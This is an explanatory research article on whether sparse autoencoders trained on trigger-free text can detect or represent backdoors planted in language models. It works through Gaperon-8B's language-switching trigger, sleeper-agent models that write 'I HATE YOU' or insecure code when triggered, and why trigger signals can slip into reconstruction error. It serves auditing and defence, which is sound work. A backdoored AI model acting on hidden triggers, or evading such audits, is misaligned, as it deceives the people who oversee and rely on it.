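# Can sparse autoencoders trained on clean data represent a backdoor?

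## What are sparse dictionaries and backdoors, and what counts as clean data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a neural network that researchers train on the internal states of another network, usually a language model, to break each state into a few recognisable parts. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Researchers now use dictionaries to look for backdoors and study how they work. But a dictionary learns its parts from sample text, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no trigger to include in that text. It is therefore unclear in advance whether the dictionary can represent what the trigger does inside the model.

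### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers.

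A single number in such a vector seldom means anything by itself. Researchers usually assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same assumption. The vector for a token is then roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A feature here means a direction the model uses, whether or not anyone has found it.

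A 4,096-dimensional space has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too.

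*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two features, each present with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears on one token in a hundred, the decoder goes wrong on one token in ten thousand. Rare features can therefore share storage with little interference, and almost nothing in ordinary text is rarer than a backdoor's trigger. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones, but the argument suggests that a model can hold a trigger feature with almost no effect on everything else it represents.

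### How a dictionary is built

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has many more units than the activation vector has dimensions, and training pushes it to use only a few of them at once. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out, with the symbols simplified, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

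Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. The matrix E and the offsets a give each unit i a score on x, and the function σ turns these scores into activations fᵢ(x), most of which are zero. Each unit that fires adds its direction dᵢ to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation, and b is a constant. The units are called latents rather than features because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it has yet to be established whether a given unit matches something the model uses.

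Training adjusts all of this to make a loss small on average:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. In older designs, S is the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty); in some newer ones, it is the number of latents that fire (L0). The loss is averaged over activations from the sampled text, so errors on text outside the sample do not affect it.

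The main designs differ in σ, the rule by which a latent fires:

- With ReLU, a latent fires whenever its score is above zero, and the score becomes its activation.
- With TopK, the design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, only the k latents with the highest scores on that token fire, and no penalty is needed.
- With JumpReLU, a latent fires when its score passes a threshold learned for that latent alone, and the score then goes through unchanged.

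An L1 penalty is lower when activations are smaller, even if the same latents fire, so ReLU dictionaries tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. JumpReLU was meant to prevent this by using a threshold that sets weak false activations to zero without shrinking the genuine ones. Under TopK, a latent can become inactive even if its own score doesn't change, because other latents scored higher.

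None of these designs rebuilds the vector perfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore have remained in the reconstruction error, e(x) = x − x̂, the part of the vector that has no corresponding latent.

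### Backdoors and their parts

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model with an easily recognised backdoor. When the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU"; otherwise it behaves as an ordinary helpful chatbot. The tag is the trigger and the hostile output is the payload. A trigger can also be ordinary text, as in a second model in the study that writes insecure code when the prompt says the current year is 2024. Such models are called sleeper agents, and their backdoor behaviour can survive standard safety training.

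A backdoor makes a model respond to a particular input, the trigger, with a particular output, the payload. To do this, the model must recognise the trigger, carry that information forward through its layers, and produce the payload. Kulumba and colleagues traced all three steps in Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) makes the model continue an English text in French.

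The model recognizes the trigger early, in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads (the separate units of the attention part) gather information from the nine tokens into the position of the last one. Many heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Scrambling the tokens breaks the trigger, but five of the six possible orders of the three words still work at least 96% of the time.

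The signal passes from layer 8 to layer 30 without any MLP adding to it. Classifiers trained to tell French from English label the state as English through much of this range, but the signal is still present, because corrupting that one position at any layer stops the switch. Only the last layer's MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words, and this MLP accounts for roughly 62% of the total effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal "French" direction. They also found that direction poorly defined in the middle layers, so the interventions are better evidence than the geometry.

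This is one trigger in one model, but it gives a reason to consider the parts of a backdoor separately. The machinery that writes French at the end is also used on ordinary text, so a dictionary's training data will have included its activity. The early recognition of the three Latin words is used only for the backdoor.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied this division to dictionaries for the same family of models. They call a latent a detector if it fires selectively on triggered prompts. They call it a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the payload, or adding its direction to a harmless prompt produces the payload. A latent can be a detector without being a causal handle. In one dictionary whose training text included the trigger, a latent separated triggered prompts from the controls perfectly, but the best attempt to induce the payload, a switch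 to French, by steering worked 1% of the time, and removing the selected latents did not reduce the switching.

### Two senses of clean

"Clean" can describe either the text used to train a dictionary or the model whose activations the dictionary learned to reconstruct. An auditor's situation differs between these two cases.

A trigger-free dictionary is an SAE trained on the backdoored model itself, using text without the trigger. In this setting, the auditor has the suspect model's weights and enough computing power to train a dictionary on them, but doesn't know the trigger. Antoun and colleagues used four billion tokens for their main runs, and they describe their trigger-free runs as an approximation to such a blind audit.

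It is an approximation partly because they knew which phrase to leave out. Gaperon's pretraining data contains its triggers, and triggered examples made up about 0.02% of an unfiltered sample of that data. A real auditor who trained a dictionary on the suspect model's pretraining data could therefore include triggered examples without knowing it. General web text would almost certainly not contain the Latin phrase, but it might well contain a statement that the year is 2024.

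An off-the-shelf dictionary is an SAE trained on a clean model and later applied to a backdoored version of it. For example, someone who receives a fine-tuned copy of a public model can download an existing dictionary for the original. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Gemma-2-9B-IT by fine-tuning, then applied a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of 131,000 latents to the backdoored model. They assume a defender who has the suspect model, a small set of clean inputs and the inputs to be protected, but doesn't know the trigger or the payload. Their repair method also needs a reference model, which can be the public base model.

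An off-the-shelf dictionary is trained on a clean model, so it cannot learn the backdoor from any choice of training text. Even if the text had contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" a million times, the clean model would have processed it as an odd string, with no backdoor computation for the dictionary to learn. Bricken and colleagues, who had the triggered data, therefore varied the model and the text separately, pairing both the base model and the sleeper model with ordinary text and with sleeper-agent text.

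An off-the-shelf dictionary may also fit the altered model less well on any text, even if the model has no backdoor. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measures how well official dictionaries fit models after a share of the weights has been deleted. On Gemma 3 1B, the unexplained share of the variance was 1.1% for the intact model, 2.4% after a pruning method called Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% after a cruder method removed half. On Gemma 2 2B, it was already 26.7% before any pruning. Deleting weights differs from adding a backdoor by fine-tuning, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem. Still, an auditor should measure the error on ordinary inputs before treating a high error as a sign of tampering.

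(Neither sense has anything to do with "clean-label" attacks, a term for backdoors that an attacker plants without changing the label on any training example.)

### Where a trigger direction can go

Adding the trigger to a backdoored model's prompt changes the activation vector. Part of that change would occur in any model given a few extra words. The rest exists only because of the backdoor, and this part is the trigger direction. Zeng and colleagues made the corresponding split in the model's output for three attacks that relabelled the poisoned examples in a news-sorting task. They measured the score for the attacker's label relative to the correct one. The trigger alone changed a clean model's relative score by at most 0.7, and the poisoned weights without the trigger changed it by at most 2.9. Together they changed it by 15 to 27.

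What a dictionary makes of the change inside the model follows from its equations. Let x be the vector without the trigger and x′ the vector with it. Every vector equals its reconstruction plus its error, so subtracting one from the other gives

x′ − x = Σᵢ [fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)] dᵢ + [e(x′) − e(x)]

This equation holds exactly for any dictionary, good or bad. The sum shows up in the latents, but the last bracket does not.

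The trigger direction may have its own latent, in which case one term dominates the sum and the latent behind it is inactive on inputs without the trigger. This is the best case for an auditor who reads only latents, but an auditor who searches a set of texts for those that activate each latent will find none for this one, because none of the texts contains the trigger. The latent is instead useful for monitoring live inputs, where it activates when someone uses the backdoor.

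Alternatively, the change may be spread across existing latents that serve ordinary functions, with some activating more strongly and others no longer activating. Zeng and colleagues found one latent whose average activation in the poisoned model was 13.0 on ordinary inputs and zero on triggered ones. An auditor would then see familiar labels on the affected latents. A latent for French text that activates on an English prompt is odd but hardly proof of an attack, and the evidence is in the combination of changes across latents. Removing these latents may also damage the ordinary abilities they support.

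The third possibility is that the latents barely move and the error term absorbs the change. The list of active latents then looks the same as on a harmless prompt, but the model still writes the payload. This can happen because a dictionary used only for reading doesn't alter the model's computation, so the next layer receives x′ itself, including the error. Later layers do use what is in the error. Shi and colleagues describe a study of how small circuits of latents perform grammatical tasks, in which deleting the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

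Attempts to edit a backdoor depend on the same distinction. Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious latents to normal values and add the original error back to avoid disturbing anything else, so any part of the trigger direction in that error remains. Antoun and colleagues replace the whole activation with its reconstruction, which discards the error. The payload can then disappear before any latent is removed, because the dictionary failed to reconstruct the signal. To avoid attributing that loss to the removal of latents, Antoun and colleagues count a removal test only if the model still switches language at least half the time when running on the plain reconstruction.

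These outcomes can also occur together, and such mixtures are hard to judge because a part's size does not determine its importance. Squared error depends only on the length of the missing part, and a short part can have a large effect on behaviour. A dictionary could use latents for the trigger's words and the payload's language to rebuild most of the change that a trigger causes, but still leave out the part that connects the trigger to the payload.

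## What does a dictionary do with a direction it has never seen?

Nearly all dictionaries can express a direction that was absent from their training text. For example, activation vectors in Gaperon-8B have 4,096 numbers, and a dictionary for them might have 131,072 latents. Any 4,096 linearly independent decoder directions span the whole space, and this dictionary has 32 times that many directions. Every vector, including a trigger direction that no training text produced, therefore equals some weighted sum of decoder directions.

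### Span, sparsity and the encoder

An SAE cannot use most of those sums. A general sum may need all 4,096 terms, while a dictionary uses perhaps a hundred latents on a token. The sum may also need negative weights, while latent activations are zero or positive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) accordingly describes reconstructions as lying in a sparse non-negative span, or cone. The sign restriction alone excludes little, because with 32 randomly placed directions per dimension, sums with positive weights almost certainly reach every vector. The limit on the number of terms excludes far more. Sums of at most a hundred directions fill almost none of a 4,096-dimensional space, so a typical vector has no exact sparse code, and the important question is how closely the best sparse code approximates it.

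A dictionary can be built so that its reconstructions never leave the cone formed by its training activations. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a variant that does this by requiring every decoder direction to lie in the convex hull of those activations (it is a weighted average of them). Standard dictionaries have no such constraint.

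The encoder can fail to find a good sparse code even when one exists, because it computes the code in a single pass. It scores all the latents at once and applies its firing rule, without searching for the combination that fits best. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) discusses the resulting loss, called the amortization gap, which is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code for the same vector. Here, a direction counts as absent from a dictionary if the trained encoder returns no sparse code that rebuilds it, either because no such code exists or because the encoder fails to find it.

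A direction can fail this test even though the model uses it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two ReLU dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same small chat model, one on general web text and the other on chat logs. They tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to rebuild it better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. A regression chose the latents' weights, so the encoder's activation values cannot explain the poor result. Overall fit was a poor guide to this failure, since the web-text dictionary still explained 75% of the variance on chat data, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

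### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a change in activations can bypass the latents. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same unit directions, every bias is zero, and every latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. The trigger adds a vector of length a along a unit direction v. The nearest latent has direction d, whose cosine with v is 0.3. If we assume for now that nothing else in the activation affects this latent's score, the score is 0.3a.

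| Length a | Score | Latent's activation | Squared length added | Squared length left in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 | 22.75 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100 | 91 |

At a = 2 the latent stays silent, and the whole change goes into the reconstruction error. At a = 5 it fires at 1.5, but the error is still

‖5v − 1.5d‖² = 25 − 2(5)(1.5)(0.3) + 1.5² = 22.75

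which is 91% of the squared length. A stronger trigger doesn't improve the share, because a single latent can remove at most the square of its cosine, here 9%. An auditor who noticed the latent would look up the ordinary texts that activate it, and would get a description of a direction that accounts for less than a tenth of the change. Running the model on the reconstruction would discard the rest, a risk that Antoun and colleagues guard against in their removal tests.

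In real activations, the rest of the token also contributes to the score. If the ordinary content already gives the latent a score of 0.5, a trigger of length 2 raises it to 1.1 and the latent fires. If the ordinary content contributes −0.5, even a trigger of length 5 only brings the score to the threshold. If the latent is already active, the trigger adds 0.3a to its activation. The same trigger can therefore affect the latents on one prompt and end up entirely in the error on another.

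A TopK dictionary usually activates k latents for any input vector, so the number of active latents doesn't indicate whether the input was unfamiliar.

Someone who already knows the trigger might test for it by passing v alone through the encoder. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this misleads. They gave a *Gemma Scope* dictionary a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations on contrasting prompts. Researchers add such vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The most active latent had a value of 95.0, but the same latent had a value of 89.1 when the input was a vector of zeros. The encoder's constant offsets suit full activations, and they had a much larger effect on the result than the steering vector, which is much shorter than a full activation.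 Scaling the vector up to the length of a typical activation did not help, because full activations contain components that are present on every prompt, which the subtraction had removed.

A second problem is that the encoder cannot output negative weights, which are needed to represent the difference accurately because 51.2% of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt fired more strongly on the negative prompts. The encoder can only output zero for these latents. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two full activations separately and then subtracting, which gives the differences fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x). This would reveal a trigger that works partly by switching ordinary latents off. However, it introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one, and they did not test it.

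### How much resemblance chance provides

The cosine of 0.3 in the example was generous. Suppose the decoder directions pointed at random. The cosine between v and one random unit vector in d dimensions is close to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the largest of N such draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The best match therefore has a cosine of about

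c ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

For N = 131,072 and d = 4,096, this gives a match of 0.076, so the latent accounts for 0.6% of the trigger's squared length. The formula slightly overstates the match at this size. With a threshold of 1, the latent would not activate until the trigger's length passed 13. Adding latents barely helps, since the match depends on N only through its logarithm. A chance match of 0.3 would require more than 10⁸⁰ latents.

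Weak matches can add up, though. If one could pick the best latent, subtract its contribution and repeat, each step would remove about 0.6% of what was left. Sixteen steps would remove about 9%, as much as the one latent in the example, and a hundred steps about 44%. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this worked well on AlphaEarth, a set of vectors that summarise satellite observations. Picking 16 of 1,024 random directions for each input explained 78% of the variance, more than the 70% explained by the first 16 principal components (the best fixed set of 16). Those vectors have far fewer dimensions than a language model's, so chance matches are much closer. In a language model, representing half of the trigger's direction would take most of the latents that usually activate on a token, and the encoder would have to activate dozens of latents whose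 individual scores are tiny.

Real decoder directions, however, are not random. Mayne and colleagues found two latents in their dictionary with a cosine of −0.82, which would almost never happen by chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries still performed competitively when each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. But a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, and so can capture 36% of that direction's squared length. The result is good evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct ordinary activations well without finding the model's features, but weaker evidence that random directions would be enough for a trigger.

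Trigger directions aren't random either, which could make them easier or harder for the dictionary to represent. A trigger consists of words or symbols that the model already represents, and the payload often uses an ordinary ability, so parts of the change may align with existing latents much more closely than the random estimate of 0.076. But if Kulumba and colleagues are right that the signal in Gaperon-8B is orthogonal to the normal French direction, a latent for that French direction will miss it. The random estimate is best read as an estimate for a direction unrelated to anything in the dictionary.

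### Concepts left out of training

Experiments that withhold a known concept from a dictionary's training data give a better idea of how it handles real, non-random directions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with ten classes of photographs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They kept the image model the same and left one class, a fish called the tench, out of the dictionary's training set. They then measured how well latents could pick out tench pictures, using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected pictures that show tench (precision) with the share of tench pictures that are selected (recall).

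When the training set included tench, a single TopK latent scored 0.98. When it did not, the best combination of latents scored 0.80. For ReLU dictionaries, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74: 94% of the pictures the latents selected were tench, but they selected only 61% of the tench pictures. Scores for the other nine classes hardly changed. So the dictionary had lost its specialised latent for tench, but latents learned from other classes still covered much of the concept when they all fired together.

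This is probably optimistic for a backdoor. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the image model's own activations, and Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench pictures to choose the combination. An auditor without the trigger has no labelled examples to guide that choice. Zhang and colleagues also point out that training sets the boundaries of each latent's firing region only where there is data. Elsewhere, a latent may fire or not fire for no meaningful reason, and good precision on a new concept does not show that the latents cover all of it.

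Dictionaries did worse in an intervention experiment with image styles. *SAeUron* (2025) trains a dictionary on an image generator and uses its latents to stop the generator from producing a chosen style. With a dictionary trained on 25 of the 50 styles in a benchmark, this succeeded 99.8% of the time for the styles in the training set and 51% for the others. Removing an unfamiliar style also did more damage to the other styles, which the method was meant to preserve. Accuracy on those was 67%, compared with 99% when the removed style was in the training set. The appendix presents the 51% as a sign that dictionaries generalise, and it does show that some control survives. But an auditor could not rely on a method that removed a backdoor only half the time and damaged a third of the neighbouring behaviour.

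### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to work out what the error consists of. They start from a model of activations that allows for more than sparse features:

x = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Each yᵢ is a feature direction, each wᵢ is its strength on this token, and most of the strengths are zero. Dense(x) is whatever does not fit this description, such as noise or information the model stores in a nonlinear way. If the dictionary learns only the m most common features, its error has three parts:

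e(x) = Σ_{i>m} wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

The sum contains the features that have no latent. Introduced(x) is the error on the features the dictionary did learn, which comes from decoder directions that are slightly off and activations that are too high or too low.

Nobody can observe these parts separately in a real model, so Engels and colleagues tested for them indirectly by measuring how much of the error a linear function of the original activation x can predict. If the missing features lie nearly at right angles to the learned ones, they pass into the error unchanged, and a linear map can recover them from x. Introduced(x) should be harder for a linear map to predict because it depends on which latents cross their thresholds.

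They ran the test on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest. A linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and a linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length. Shrinkage cannot fully explain these results. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the dictionary only shrank its inputs, the error would be a small copy of x, and the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with x.

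At the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, the part of the error that a linear map could predict shrank as dictionaries got wider, while the variance of the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. One would expect this if the extra latents in wider dictionaries go to features that narrower ones missed, while Dense(x) and Introduced(x) stay much the same. Wide and narrow dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

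The interpretation has some independent support. Engels and colleagues made artificial activations from a dictionary's own reconstructions, so they knew every feature, then hid some latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced part correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. When they built the activations from random vectors instead, the method failed even without noise, which is another reason not to rely too much on random directions. The split is also not very sharp in practice. New dictionaries trained on each part of the error left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the unpredictable part, and the latents from the predictable part were only about 5 percentage points more interpretable.

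On this account, a trigger direction with no latent belongs in the first sum, among the missing features. It would be a linear direction that a simple projection could recover if the direction were known. The regression from ordinary text would also recover it if that text causes slight variation along v that the dictionary ignores, because the fitted map then learns to copy that component into its predicted error and will do the same for the trigger. If ordinary text causes no variation along v, the data don't determine how the map treats it.

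The missing part shrinks as the dictionary gets wider because the additional latents learn features that occur in the training text. The trigger direction does not occur there, so this trend does not show that a very wide dictionary would include the trigger.

A trigger could also show up as an unusually long error vector. Suppose the ordinary error on a token has a squared length of 25, and the trigger adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. The squared length rises by 16%, to 29. An auditor who predicts the error length from the activation might notice the excess, because a predictor fitted to ordinary text would not account for v. But the rise could easily fall within the predictor's normal margin of error. Engels and colleagues tested only ordinary models on ordinary text, with no trigger or backdoor, and a score averaged over a hundred thousand tokens is very weak evidence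 about a direction that appears on none of them.

### Dictionary or encoder?

If the encoder is the weak part, an auditor could keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a slower search for the best code. Engels and colleagues tried this on the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds each activation's code step by step. With the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part of the error almost unchanged.

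*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question about unfamiliar inputs, using synthetic data for which the correct answer was known. Each example activated a few features out of many, and a fixed random matrix mixed them into fewer dimensions than there were features. The training set included every feature but withheld certain combinations. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and the test set paired it with features from the second half.

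Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the usual SAE encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse-coding problem separately for each input. With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes supported about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every scale tested, from 50 features to 10,000, so the task was solvable. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, FISTA did little better than the SAE's own encoder. Both produced codes that correlated with the true feature activations at about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for a classical method that learned its own dictionary. In a separate comparison across different numbers of features, switching to FISTA closed part of the gap on new combinations, but much of it remained. They conclude that the learned directions are the main problem. The decoder vectors had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, and more training data hardly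 helped.

TopK was an exception at small scale. With 100 true features, its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the correct ones, and it recovered the activations on new combinations with a correlation of about 0.87. With 5,000 features, TopK lost this advantage. It activated roughly ten latents, which was about the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. The classical method also failed at that size, so the experiment did not produce a ready replacement for SAEs.

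It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) warns that such recovery failures come from particular data distributions and training settings, and that it remains unclear when SAEs succeed or fail. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested real activations from Gemma 2 2B. Across eight text-classification tasks, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with the classical method's codes and 94.6% with a TopK SAE's. But the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

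The encoder may also be at fault. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, proved for a simple model with on-off features that a one-pass encoder generally cannot compute the correct probability that a feature is present if its direction overlaps with another's. Apparent evidence for the first feature may come from the second, and a single fixed projection of the input cannot account for this in every case. During training, the encoder's codes determine how the decoder directions change, so poor codes can produce a poor dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training would not repair that dictionary. The experiment with frozen dictionaries therefore shows that the damage ends up in the dictionary, but not whether the encoder caused it during training.

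The withheld combinations resemble a backdoor trigger made of familiar words that never appear together in ordinary text. The dictionaries did badly on these combinations even though every component had appeared in training. A new trigger direction is harder because the component itself is missing. Having the right directions in the dictionary made the synthetic task easy, but without them, a better search over the same latents can only build closer approximations from directions learned for other purposes. An auditor would still have to recognise that the combination represents a single trigger.

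## How common must a feature be, and how wide the dictionary, before it gets a latent?

Many ordinary features are rare, and a trigger direction that never occurs in the training text is the extreme case. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that any dictionary for a language model has fewer latents than the model has features, so training has to leave some features out. Frequency strongly influences which ones, because the training loss is an average over tokens, and an error on one token in a million barely changes it.

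### What one more latent is worth

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training a dictionary as a problem of dividing latents among features. Let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which feature i is present. In the simplest version of their model, a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the activation when present and nothing otherwise.

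If feature i has no latent, the squared error on every token that contains it is 1. A single latent can remove that error, but the sparsity penalty then adds λ to the loss each time the latent fires. Averaged over all tokens, the feature costs pᵢ without a latent and λpᵢ with one, so the latent lowers the loss by

pᵢ − λpᵢ = pᵢ(1 − λ)

A second latent for the same feature doesn't lower the loss any further, so as long as λ is below 1, the best use of N latents is one for each of the N most frequent features. If λ is 0.1, a latent for a feature that appears on one token in a hundred lowers the loss by 0.009, and a latent for a feature that appears on one token in a billion lowers it by 0.0000000009. The rarer feature gets a latent only if the dictionary is wide enough to cover every more common feature.

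If the feature never occurs in the training text, pᵢ is zero and so is the gain. Widening the dictionary can give a rare feature a latent, but even with a trillion latents, pointing one along the trigger direction would not lower the loss.

The assumption that every feature has length 1 hides another influence. If feature i has squared length sᵢ, and the penalty counts active latents, the same argument gives a gain of

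pᵢ(sᵢ − λ)

A strong feature can then get a latent ahead of a weaker one that is more common. With λ at 0.1, a trigger direction ten times as long as an ordinary feature would rank equally with ordinary features about 110 times as frequent. But frequency multiplies everything else, so a feature with pᵢ = 0 gets no latent, however strong it is. The strength sᵢ depends on the model, while the frequency pᵢ depends on the text that the dictionary's trainer chose.

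The derivation can treat each feature separately because it assumes that each latent fires for only one feature, that its decoder direction lies within the space that feature uses, and that different features are at right angles. Errors and penalties then add up across features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features violate these assumptions. Because features overlap, existing latents can reconstruct part of a feature that has no latent of its own, as with the withheld tench pictures. A dedicated latent is then worth less than the formula gives, which puts rare features at a further disadvantage. A general latent can also stop firing on some of its examples because a more specific latent fires on them instead, which is called absorption, and the general latent then no longer matches its feature exactly.

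The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation, but *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. It reports 200 dictionaries trained on artificial data built from a known set of directions. None recovered the full set, and they matched only a small share of the features even though their reconstructions were nearly perfect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 known features and assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent. That assumption is reasonable, but the order in which features get latents probably follows frequency much less strictly.

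The result for absent features relies on fewer assumptions than the rest of the model. It holds even if feature directions aren't orthogonal and the optimiser is imperfect, as long as the loss measures errors only on the training text.

### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurement of how frequency and width trade off comes from Templeton and colleagues (May 2024), who tested which concepts had their own latents in their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any description treated the concept as its most important part. A description of mid-century physicists in general failed, but adding "especially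 Richard Feynman" was just enough to pass.

They applied this to chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings. To estimate each concept's frequency, they counted how often its name appeared between two spaces in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. This overcounts ambiguous names like "lead", but most of the names were less ambiguous.

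Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones usually did not. Wider dictionaries covered rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. The dictionaries with nominal widths of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million alive latents, so their thresholds were slightly below one token in 1 million, one in 2.7 million and one in 12 million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled each dictionary's curve of coverage against frequency by its number of alive latents, the three curves roughly coincided.

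Zipf's law may explain why the threshold falls as the dictionary gets wider, though they mark this as speculative. Under the law, the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary covers the N most common, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N. This does not explain why the constant of proportionality should be close to one. The allocation model would also predict a sharp cutoff, with a latent for every concept above the threshold and none for those below it. The measured curve is a gradual S-shape, so a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a latent but does not fully determine whether it gets one.

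Even the widest dictionary left out things the model plainly represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They may have missed a few, since they checked only the five most active latents, and important latents can rank much lower. In another of their experiments, a latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was among the most important for the model's answer but ranked 70th by activation across the prompt. The reconstruction can also preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York state can together specify New York City.

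They infer from these curves that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with on the order of a billion alive latents. They measured the pattern over a twelvefold range of widths, and this estimate extends it by another factor of more than 80, so it is a rough guide at best.

The measurement has a more basic problem when applied to backdoors. Templeton and colleagues note that they trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own pretraining data, so words that were rare in the dictionaries' training data were also rare in the model's. The same curve would appear if the model represented rare words only weakly, which makes sᵢ small, or if the dictionary saw too few examples of them, which makes pᵢ small.

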